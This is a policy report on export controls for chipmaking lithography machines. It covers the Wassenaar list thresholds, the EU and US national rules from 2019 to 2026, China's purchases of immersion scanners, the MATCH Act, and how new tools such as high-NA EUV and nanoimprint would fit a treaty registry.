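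### The lithography entry

The lithography entry is 3.B.1.f in the Wassenaar list and 3B001.f in the EU's copy, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) reproduces in full. It covers a scanner, or the older kind of machine called a stepper, in either of two cases. One is that its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. The other is that its "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF) is 45 nm or less, by this formula:

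MRF = K × λ / NA

This is the Rayleigh criterion that ASML uses, with k1 written as K and fixed at 0.35. For a DUV immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35, it gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nm, so the scanner falls just outside the 45 nm limit. The scanner also falls outside the wavelength limit, because its light is at 193 nm, not below it.

No ordinary immersion scanner could reach a score of 45 nm, because that would require an NA of 1.50. The NA cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid under the lens, which for water is about 1.44 at this wavelength. A manufacturer could improve the machine's overlay and speed by any amount without bringing it onto the list.

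The entry controls EUV scanners by wavelength alone, so high-NA EUV needed no amendment, and neither would an EUV scanner from a new maker. The entry has separate criteria for machines that print without projecting light. It covers imprint tools that can produce features of 45 nm or less. It also covers electron-beam tools that write directly on the wafer if the beam is 15 nm wide or narrower, or if the overlay error is under 27 nm. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's parties, Wassenaar members use the same procedure to add a new kind of machine as to adjust an existing limit.

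The entry also covers specially designed components and accessories, including scanner parts that a state might buy separately. In the EU's version, the list explicitly applies to used goods as well as new ones. There is no functional definition that covers other tools, so a wholly new way of printing would have to be added to the list.

### A list that lets old machines go

Wassenaar members have tended to relax these limits as technology spreads. In an early revision they lowered the resolution limit from 500 to 350 nm, so coarser machines were no longer controlled. After the December 2012 plenary the wavelength limit was still 245 nm, so the entry covered every 193 nm scanner, including immersion models. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) shows that the wavelength limit had fallen to 193 nm by January 2022, and immersion scanners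 were no longer on the list. The members may have made this change in December 2014, since the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) includes chipmaking equipment among the entries revised that year. Both limits were the same in November 2025 as in January 2022.

The members did not make the same change to a related entry for masks. In 2012 they had limited their control on certain phase-shift masks to those for lithography equipment with a wavelength below 245 nm, to match the scanner entry at the time. The EU's 2025 text still uses that figure. The shared list therefore includes some masks for DUV immersion scanners but not the scanners themselves. The members may have intended this, but it looks much like the nuclear suppliers' mismatch between rotors and mandrels.

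Relaxing the limits makes sense for export controls. According to The Star, the criteria for listing an item include whether buyers can get it outside the group and whether governments can control it effectively. In 2011 the members removed a class of machines that deposit thin films using plasma. They had concluded that the equipment was widely available and had overwhelmingly civil uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). In 2025 the EU reimposed controls on machines in that class that fill gaps less than 25 nm wide.

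A registry should not follow the Wassenaar practice of deleting items that have become common. Once a second country learns to build a scanner, an exporter has less reason to withhold its own, but inspectors have more machines to count. A treaty that borrowed the Wassenaar text would therefore need to keep such tools on its list.

### What Russia has blocked

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says several proposed additions failed because of a Russian veto. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting controls that members had already proposed and discussed within the Arrangement. The chairs' public statements on the 2024 and 2025 plenaries do not mention the failed proposals, so there is no official public account of what Russia opposed or why.

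*Technical Proposals*, an undated annex on a Latvian government portal, is the best guide to the contents. It lists 20 items in Wassenaar numbering, 15 of them in electronics. They include quantum computers, chips for AI data centres, etching and deposition machines, and masks for EUV scanners and the thin membranes that protect them. The annex presents the items as additions to the agreed controls and removes none of those controls. It does not record who objected to each item, and some may have lacked support for other reasons.

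Its lithography item would cover DUV immersion scanners again. It keeps the 45 nm limit but lowers K to 0.25, so the same machine's calculated resolution is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 36 nm. The machine's "dedicated chuck overlay", which is its overlay when the same scanner prints both patterns, must also be 1.50 nm or less.

| Machine | Agreed entry (K = 0.35) | Proposed entry (K = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
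| Dry DUV scanner (193 nm, NA 0.93) | 73 nm, not covered | 52 nm, not covered |
| DUV immersion scanner (193 nm, NA 1.35) | 50 nm, not covered | 36 nm, covered if overlay is 1.50 nm or less |
| EUV scanner, any NA | Covered by wavelength | Covered by wavelength |

The new value of K, 0.25, is a clever choice because it is the physical minimum, so better processing can never make a scanner print finer than its official score in one pass. With K at 0.35, chipmakers can already print finer than the score. The new value also permanently separates dry machines from immersion ones, because a lens working through air cannot have an NA above 1 and so cannot score below 48 nm. The overlay limit is more vulnerable, because a machine rated at 1.6 nm when sold could drop below the limit after an upgrade.

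### What still passed

The plenary has continued to adopt less contentious changes. According to NTI, members agreed on new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and technology for making certain metal powders, and a clarified entry on coated wafers for chipmaking.

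In December 2025 the members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They deleted certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they considered to have no military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no change to lithography and, unlike the statement for 2024, reports no new controls. These omissions may only reflect what the members discussed that year, but they fit SIPRI's description of "incremental updates".

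The next plenary, chaired by South Korea, is due in Vienna in December 2026 and will mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No outcome had appeared by 5 December.

### How the EU and the UK adopted the blocked entries

Individual governments acted first. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan wrote their own lithography rules, and Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* also mentions national controls on emerging technologies in France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom.

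An EU-wide version raised a legal problem because, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the European Commission accepts that it cannot impose uniform export controls independently of the international groups, except for surveillance technology. The Commission avoided this limit by interpreting broadly what counts as an international commitment. On 23 May 2025 the EU's member states informed it that they had all accepted "further commitments", including as members of Wassenaar, to control additional items. The European Commission (2025) argued in its explanatory memorandum that its power to update the EU list covered commitments that member states had made as Wassenaar members, even though the Arrangement had not yet added the items to its own list.

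The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 September. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had two months to object. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day, 176 days after the governments' notice. It binds all 27 EU states, including Cyprus, which is not a member of Wassenaar.

According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the EU list had never included such items before. The new entries form a "500 series", with a 5 in the middle of the number, so that exporters can tell them apart from the agreed ones. The lithography entry is 3B501.f, and the slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates* give ASML's DUV equipment as an example of what it covers.

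At first 3B501.f also repeated the agreed entry's line on wavelengths shorter than 193 nm, so the EU list covered EUV scanners twice. The proposal was meant to replace the whole old entry, and the Commission probably copied that line when it added the new text alongside the old entry. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Corrección de errores del Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2025/2003 de la Comisión* (2026) removed the duplicate. The EU now controls EUV scanners under the agreed entry and the better DUV immersion scanners under its own entry.

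The United Kingdom presented matching regulations to Parliament on 17 November 2025. *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (Akritidis, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives 16 December as their planned start date, a month after the EU's. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks entries that come from international groups with code letters, such as W for Wassenaar.

The EU has already made another update, so its way around the deadlock is becoming a second list with its own yearly revision. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), this update combined the changes agreed internationally in 2025 with further commitments by EU members of Wassenaar. It took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists additions to the chipmaking entries for EUV lithography and masks,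 molybdenum and ruthenium deposition, and machines that clean single wafers.

### Speed against a shared list

The main argument for the workaround is that it works. DUV immersion scanners had no prospect of returning to the agreed list while Russia objected, and the EU controlled them within six months of its members' commitment. The same update included the changes that the Wassenaar plenary had agreed in December 2024, which took 11 months to reach EU law. Comparing the two periods slightly overstates the workaround's speed, because the blocked proposals had already been under discussion for an unknown time before May 2025. The workaround also required consensus within the EU, because the Commission relied on acceptance by every EU government, and a single refusal could have put the legal basis in doubt.

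Within Europe the workaround has reduced fragmentation. Goods move freely inside the EU, so a company in a state that doesn't control exports of a machine can buy it from a state that does, then export it from home. The Commission calls this "forum shopping" and has warned of an "incoherent patchwork" of national rules, according to WorldECR. A common EU entry prevents this for the items it covers, but governments still keep separate lists for others. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the Commission's July 2026 compilation of these lists, which any EU state may use to require licences for goods on another state's list.

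India, Russia, Turkey and the other members outside the EU are not committed to the 500 series unless they adopt it themselves. Wassenaar members report to one another on the dual-use sales they make or refuse to countries outside the group, and an item missing from the shared list may also be missing from those reports. A manufacturer now has to check the same scanner against two resolution formulas in the EU list, and perhaps a third rule if it exports from outside the EU.

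In 2022 China's foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing groups into a new COCOM, The Star reports. That complaint has more substance when Western members adopt a list without Russia's agreement than it had when the whole group decided. But SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing arrangements, so the members apparently still value a forum where they can agree on some items, such as parachutes, even though they can't agree on scanners.

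### Why a registry with rivals could not do the same

Export controls can work without the buyer's consent. The established makers of DUV immersion and EUV scanners are in the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments can refuse export licences without Russia's agreement. Russia's veto therefore blocked a common text but did not prevent restrictions on sales of the machines.

A registry needs the cooperation of the state where each machine is located. If the EU, Japan and the United States agreed to declare a new tool class, the registry would cover all of their own machines but none of those in a rival state that refused. They could also report their companies' sales to that rival, much as some states voluntarily report nuclear exports to the IAEA. Those reports would reveal scanners the rival had imported from them, but not scanners it had built itself.

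A declaring state would also reveal to other governments how many machines it has and where they are. Export controls, by contrast, hurt mainly the buyer, although they cost the seller revenue. Few governments would keep declaring their machines for long while their main competitor did not. The willing states might therefore adopt an entry quickly but soon abandon it.

A treaty could borrow wording from the Wassenaar list, which specialists have already tested against real machines. China may be reluctant to accept wording it had no part in drafting. But its justice ministry said in 2024 that some of the dual-use items China already controls, including drones, came from the list.

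## National lithography thresholds and their repeated revision, 2019 to 2026

The Netherlands, Japan and the United States restricted sales of DUV immersion scanners to China under their own laws, without waiting for the Wassenaar members to agree. They could do this because ASML is Dutch, Nikon is Japanese, and American firms supply important parts of ASML's machines. The three governments changed their rules seven times between October 2022 and December 2024. One limit lasted only a year, and Chinese chipmakers bought immersion scanners in large numbers while the rules were changing.

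### A refusal in 2019 and an end-use rule in 2022

The first restriction, on EUV scanners, required no change to any list because they already needed an export licence under the Wassenaar entry. *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reported that the Dutch government has barred ASML from shipping them to China since 2019. EUV scanners are easy to define because no other scanner uses 13.5 nm light, so a manufacturer cannot design one that falls just short of the limit. The definition has needed no technical adjustment in seven years.

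It is harder to know where the machines are. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington feared one of its most advanced machines had ended up in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV scanner there, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). A registry of serial numbers and locations is meant to show where each machine is.

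On 7 October 2022, the United States issued a rule that created a new list entry for chipmaking equipment. The entry covered machines that deposit thin films but set no limit for scanners. The rule instead controlled scanners by destination, requiring exporters to get a licence for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips.

Companies found this hard to apply. In comments summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), several asked the government to publish a list of the factories concerned, because two exporters could reach different conclusions about the same customer. The bureau also preferred to name companies but said no such list would be complete. An exporter who did not know what kind of chips a factory made would still have to apply for a licence.

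### The thresholds of 2023

In January 2023 Dutch and Japanese officials went to Washington for talks. Two days after the White House confirmed their visit, a source told the Associated Press that both countries had agreed to restrict sales to China. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had said his government would discuss the subject only "in a very limited way", and ASML said it knew no details. The three governments have never published the agreement. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that it covers tools above certain performance thresholds.

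The thresholds became public as each government issued its own rule. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and covered a broad range of chipmaking equipment, including DUV immersion lithography tools. The Dutch rule followed in September and required a licence for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better, which in ASML's range meant the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and newer models.

The American rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, also changed the resolution test. It kept the 45 nm limit but set K at 0.25, as in the blocked Wassenaar proposal, instead of the agreed entry's 0.35. A DUV immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35 therefore scores 36 nm instead of 50 nm and falls within the limit. Dry DUV scanners still fall outside it, so the test now in effect separates immersion scanners from dry ones.

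The rules then use overlay to separate the better immersion scanners from the rest. The American rule uses "dedicated chuck overlay", the same single-machine measure as the Wassenaar proposal. It is one of several overlay tests that ASML runs, according to Raaijmakers in the Dutch trade magazine *Bits & Chips*. Bart Paarhuis of ASML explained in the magazine that poor overlay reduces the contact area between features in different layers, which raises resistance and makes the chip slower and less efficient. The single-machine test understates the overlay error in production because factories often print successive layers on different scanners, which tend to align less well with one another.

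The rule has two overlay bands, one up to 1.50 nm and the other from there to 2.4 nm. A single limit of 2.4 nm would cover the same machines, but the bands are separate because they are treated differently in law. American export law normally applies to a foreign-made product only if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. For the second band, the bureau set that share at zero, so one American component is enough. It made an exception for machines that the exporting country controls itself. Dutch law already covered the first band, which is presumably why the bureau did not set the share at zero there. The second band brought in ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

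Dutch controls stopped at 1.50 nm in 2023, but that threshold is a poor guide to which machines can make advanced chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had already made and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without an EUV scanner. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the 1980 series can produce such chips through multi-patterning.

The 2023 rule also corrected the previous rule. The bureau had received 43 comments on the chipmaking controls, and it dropped an entry for certain cobalt deposition machines after a commenter pointed out that factories had used such equipment for 65 nm chips for more than a decade. In several other entries, it replaced "capable of" with wording about what a machine is designed to do, because the old phrase could cover tools for older chips. Wassenaar members had removed controls on certain plasma etching machines in 2015 because countries outside the group also made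 them, but the bureau now imposed new controls on a more precise generation.

Many commenters thought the government should have secured Wassenaar's approval first. The bureau answered that the danger was too urgent to wait and said it was imposing the controls "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". Three years later, the scanner controls were still not on Wassenaar's shared list.

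### The revisions of 2024

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government published its own licence requirement for the second band, which the American rule had already covered for ten months. The requirement took effect the next day. ASML then had to apply to The Hague for licences to sell the 1970i and 1980i. Previously, it had needed to apply to Washington for some of these sales.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on the same day, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024), which added controls on chipmaking, quantum and 3D-printing items. According to Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), the rule also created a standing framework, with a new licence exception, for controls that allies adopt together outside the established groups. The US government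 had stopped treating such controls as a temporary substitute for a Wassenaar decision.

The last major American revision came on 2 December 2024. It added eight list entries and revised eight more, covering chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory and related software, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The American Enterprise Institute says the revision restricted software that could unlock DUV scanners for multi-patterning. The restriction was a response to upgrades of machines already sold.

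The December rule also extended American control over foreign-made equipment bound for certain named companies. But ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* shows that the extension left out the paragraph containing the scanner thresholds. Sales of the better immersion scanners therefore still depended heavily on Dutch and Japanese licensing.

| In force | Government | What changed for scanners | ASML models affected |
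|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Refused to allow EUV exports to China | All EUV scanners |
| October 2022 | United States | Licence needed for equipment going to advanced Chinese factories | No model singled out |
| July 2023 | Japan | New list of chipmaking equipment | None, as it applies to exports from Japan |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Overlay of 1.50 nm or better | NXT:2000i and newer |
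| November 2023 | United States | K of 0.25, with overlay bands up to 1.50 nm and 2.4 nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i added |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licence for the second overlay band | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| September 2024 | United States | Framework for controls shared with allies | No model singled out |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on software for upgrading DUV scanners | Installed DUV scanners |

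The Biden administration updated American chip controls about once a year. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, finds no substantive American update since December 2024. The Trump administration has been reluctant to tighten the rules and has considered loosening some. The EU-wide entry for immersion scanners came in November 2025.

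### How many scanners China bought

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres report that ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024 and estimate that Chinese companies received close to 90 of them. Fedasiuk and Torres argue for much tighter controls.

ASML's 129 immersion scanners are among its 374 DUV machines of all kinds. That figure is consistent with ASML's own total of 418 new and used systems for that year, which leaves 44 for EUV. The 129 do not include Nikon's scanners. Based on the paper's estimate that ASML accounted for 90 percent of immersion shipments, the world total would be about 143.

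The Chinese figure is less certain. Fedasiuk and Torres apply Chinese buyers' 70 percent share of ASML's immersion sales to the total of 129 machines, which gives 0.70 × 129, or about 90. If the 70 percent refers to revenue, this method is accurate only if Chinese buyers paid the same average price as other customers. If they paid $60 million per machine because they bought older models, while other customers paid $80 million, they would have received about 98 machines. The estimate is reasonable as a rough count, but a registry would need an exact one.

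The paper's estimate of what the machines could produce is much more speculative. It assumes a ceiling of 2.4 million wafer passes a year for each scanner, or 275 wafers an hour without stopping. Ninety scanners could then make 216 million passes. A 7 nm chip has about a dozen critical layers, and if each needs four passes, one wafer uses 48. That would allow 4.5 million wafers a year, in line with the paper's "several million". The calculation leaves out maintenance, the other layers that need immersion, and all the ordinary chips that the same factories make.

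Even a small part of that capacity would be enough for Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips. According to the paper, Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies, the main pieces of silicon in its AI chips, in 2026. At only ten good dies per wafer, this would take 160,000 wafers, less than 4 percent of the theoretical total. On these figures, a shortage of scanners is probably not Huawei's main constraint. The paper names memory and packaging as other bottlenecks, and estimates China's capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's.

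Multi-patterning is also expensive. Estimates suggest that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of its chips work. Most of the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 reportedly used TSMC silicon stockpiled before sanctions, so those shipments are weak evidence of what China's own scanners can do.

The paper argues that governments should control scanners by what they can produce and refuse any sale to China by default. It objects that current rules depend too much on which company is buying and what it says it will make. That is a fair criticism of how licences work, but the American and Dutch lists already set limits on wavelength, resolution and overlay. The dispute is mostly about where to set those limits and how strictly to apply them.

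### The MATCH Act

Congress is now trying to write the controls into law. The MATCH Act was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The original bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and named five Chinese companies for further restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ChinaTalk later described the bill as naming three companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, along with any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

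The bill would require the administration to keep the existing controls, so no later president could remove them alone. It would also give allies 150 days to match American rules, including a ban on servicing machines already in the affected factories. If allies did not, the United States would claim control over their companies' equipment because it relies on American technology.

In July 2026 Senate negotiators planned to include the MATCH Act and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).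 As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

The Dutch government has fought the proposed US MATCH Act all year. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against the bill, and while there announced that the Netherlands would join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains based on a non-binding declaration. In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It objected on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

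The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute puts the company's total 2024 sales to China at nearly $12 billion.

China has objected since the start. In January 2023 its foreign ministry said that trade curbs would disrupt supply chains and called on other countries to uphold the multilateral trade system. Beijing repeated the warning about supply chains in July 2026, when the bills moved towards the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China objects to other governments deciding what it may buy, not to a particular threshold, so a better formula would not resolve its objection.

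The ban on servicing may matter more than the limits on sales. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without their makers' engineers. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of those engineers are Chinese and could keep working for the factories. Other suppliers could also copy many of the parts. But ChinaTalk is much less confident that China could keep ASML's lithography machines running.

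Servicing could also help verify a treaty, because ASML's field engineers know where its machines are, how well they work and what upgrades they have had. In 2023, responding to a commenter's concern that Chinese buyers might secretly resell equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that manufacturers usually keep staff in their customers' factories. If the MATCH Act removed those engineers from the most advanced Chinese factories, a future inspectorate would lose one of the few independent sources for checking China's declarations.

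### How long the limits lasted

The refusal to export EUV scanners has lasted seven years. The end-use rule was the only American control aimed at immersion scanners for 13 months, until the United States added thresholds in November 2023. The Dutch limit of 1.50 nm lasted 12 months before the government extended its controls to the second band. The American limit of 2.4 nm seems to have stood for three years, but politics is a better explanation for this than good drafting. The administration stopped issuing major updates while critics kept arguing that the controls were too weak.

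The EUV limit lasted because it follows a physical difference between two kinds of machine. The overlay limits separate machines of the same kind, and ASML improves overlay from one model to the next. The overlay limits also depended on what each ally would accept at the time. The Netherlands adopted the wider limit only after the United States had claimed control over the affected machines.

The American Enterprise Institute says that the delay in Dutch controls gave Chinese companies two years, from 2022 to 2024, to stockpile equipment. This is true of the 1970i and 1980i, but the better models had needed a Dutch licence since September 2023. Buyers also had plenty of warning. Japan's rule came about six months after the first reports of the three-country deal, and the Dutch rule came about seven months after them. When the United States set the 2.4 nm limit, anyone could see which machines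 the Netherlands was likely to restrict next, so the one-day notice in September 2024 surprised few people.

Advance warning of tighter rules probably encouraged stockpiling, but the size of the effect is still unknown. China's 70 percent share of ASML's immersion sales in 2024 is consistent with stockpiling, as is the fall in ASML's worldwide sales of new systems from 380 in 2024 to 300 in 2025. But China was also building factories for ordinary chips, and the worldwide total includes many machines that no rule covered. Monthly deliveries by model, before and after each rule, would be much better evidence.

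Secrecy did little to prevent a rush to buy tools before the new limit took effect, since news of the deal leaked within days. A government can avoid such a rush by bringing a new limit into force immediately, but only if its allies act on the same day, and in 2023 and 2024 they acted months apart.

Advance notice of a new entry is less of a problem for a registry than for export controls, because having to declare a scanner does not stop anyone from buying it. A chipmaker therefore gains nothing by ordering early, provided that the new entry also covers machines already in use. A registry could also omit the overlay limit, which exporting governments used to keep selling some immersion scanners while refusing others. An inspectorate could record them all. At the 2024 rate, it would record about 143 new machines a year, plus those already installed, including several hundred in China.

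## New lithography tools, 2023 to 2026, and what each would require of the list

In 2023, an inspectorate could have covered the machines that mattered by recording every DUV immersion and EUV scanner. Since then, ASML has delivered its first high-NA scanners, a Chinese state company has begun building immersion scanners, and several start-ups have raised money for printing methods that need no conventional lens or mirror system. A well-worded list would already cover some of these tools, but others would need a new entry, and one technique involves no new machine that a treaty could list.

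This section uses three sample entries. The first, a model list, names the scanners that chipmakers were using at the start of 2023. The second, a threshold entry, covers any machine that prints with light at a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or that has a resolution of 45 nm or finer by the standard formula with k1 at 0.25. The third, a functional entry, covers "equipment especially designed or prepared to pattern advanced logic or memory chips". The model list covers none of the tools described below, so the remaining comparison is between the threshold and functional entries.

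### High-NA EUV and its successor

A high-NA scanner makes its light the same way other EUV machines do. A laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into plasma that emits 13.5 nm light (Reuters, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Mirrors direct the light to the mask and then to the wafer. The high-NA version has larger final mirrors, which improve the resolution from about 12 nm to about 7 nm at a k1 of 0.3.

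In September 2026, four customers were running ten of ASML's high-NA EUV scanners, and three more scanners were being shipped or installed, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on an ASML talk in Taiwan (*ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运*, 2026). The scanners had exposed 1.35 million wafers in total and were available for work 84 percent of the time. The EXE:5200B, the first model meant for volume production, had reached 135 wafers an hour. At that speed and availability, one machine could expose about 990,000 wafers in a year, so the total was less than a year and a half's work for a single machine. Chipmakers have evidently used the scanners mostly for development so far. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, writes that production is beginning to ramp up and that adoption now depends on whether chipmakers can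 justify the extra cost.

ASML's annual report lists the same model at 175 wafers an hour. The two figures probably reflect different test conditions, such as how much light each wafer receives. A treaty that set a threshold on output would have to specify those conditions, just as it has to specify k1.

The threshold entry covers high-NA machines by wavelength, and nobody disputes that they are for advanced chips. Both points also hold for hyper-NA scanners, the next step ASML has discussed. Only an entry that named particular NA values would fail to cover them. With an NA of about 0.75, a hyper-NA scanner would print features of about 5 nm (0.3 × 13.5 nm / 0.75). ASML does not appear to have set a firm delivery date.

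### New scanners from China and Japan

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in August 2023, has started producing DUV immersion scanners, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It reportedly plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC. The scanners work on the same principle as ASML's, but a source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's machines. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations.

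Even the maker's identity is unclear to outsiders. In September the Financial Times reported that SMIC and Huawei were testing a scanner co-developed by Yuliangsheng, another Shanghai company (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). But Aishengna has reportedly absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, and the two companies share an address, so both reports may describe the same machine. It uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both statements are true, the lenses probably reached China inside ASML machines or through an intermediary.

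Using the resolution formula to tell whether the threshold entry covers this scanner requires knowing its NA. With k1 at 0.25, a 193 nm machine needs an NA of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nm. Modern immersion scanners exceed that easily, but ASML's earliest ones had an NA below 1. An overlay limit would require a second unpublished number. Under the functional entry, the Chinese government could say that the machine was for ordinary chips, and for some customers this would be true. A simpler entry, "any scanner that prints with 193 nm light through a liquid", avoids both problems because an inspector can see whether a machine has a water system without any figures from its maker.

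China also has an EUV prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished it early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not produced working chips. The government's target for producing them was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

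A separate Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that month. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) puts its output at 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use hundreds. Langdao promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within the next decade. The threshold entry covers a Chinese EUV scanner by wavelength, whenever one is built, but it is still undecided when an unfinished prototype becomes a scanner that a state must declare.

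In late November 2026 Canon announced the FPA-6300AS6, its first 193 nm scanner since 2002, with orders opening in December. It is a dry machine for memory chips, power chips and sensors, with an NA of up to 0.93, an overlay of 4 nm and a stated resolution of 65 nm, according to 快科技's *时隔24年重返DUV光刻机市场！佳能新机精度4nm* (2026). That resolution corresponds to a k1 of about 0.31. At a k1 of 0.25, the resolution would be 52 nm, which is still outside the limit.

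Leaving this scanner off the list seems reasonable. Four-step patterning could in theory take it from 52 nm to 13 nm, but an overlay error of 4 nm would be nearly a third of each line's width. However, the margin depends on overlay, which improves over time. Japanese media compared the machine with a 2012 Canon model on the same platform that had an overlay of 15 nm.

### Nanoimprint, self-assembly and electron beams

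Nanoimprint machines press a template into a soft coating on the wafer, harden the coating and lift the template away. No lens shrinks the pattern, so the template must carry every feature at its final size. Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C has an overlay of 1.8 nm, according to *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The article says large memory makers have validated the method, but its use for advanced logic is still exploratory because logic chips need dozens of precisely aligned layers and very few defects. Contact also wears the template out, and manufacturers cannot yet predict how long one will last.

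Sources differ on how far nanoimprint has progressed. The same article says Canon's machine has entered high-volume production. But *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン* (2026), in the September issue of the Japanese business magazine FACTA, still treats the technology as the test of Canon's ambitions after about ten years of development. The Japanese printing company DNP plans to mass-produce templates with 10 nm lines in 2027, but is aiming for only 4 billion yen in sales in its 2030 financial year. That is a small fraction of the roughly $250 million price of one EUV scanner, which suggests DNP expects the market to stay small.

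The resolution formula does not apply to nanoimprint tools, which have no projection optics and therefore no NA. Many of them harden the coating with ultraviolet light, but its wavelength does not determine feature size. The threshold entry would need a separate line for imprint tools based on the smallest feature they can produce, as the Wassenaar list already has. A functional entry would cover Canon's machine and probably exclude imprint machines made for other industries.

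There are many of those other machines. In June 2026 the Chinese company Prinano delivered an imprint tool to a Shenzhen maker of photonic chips, which carry light instead of electrical signals. Uko (2026), in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*, reports that the tool works on 8-inch wafers and that Prinano claims a 90 percent saving. A rival in Qingdao makes 30 imprint machines a year, largely for augmented-reality lenses and biological chips. A line covering every imprint tool that can print 45 nm features would probably catch more of these machines than new Chinese scanners, at least in 2026.

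Limiting the entry to machines for 12-inch wafers, the standard size for advanced logic, would remove much of this burden but create a loophole. A government willing to pay could still make AI chips on 8-inch wafers, which have 44 percent of the area, if it had the other equipment needed for that size.

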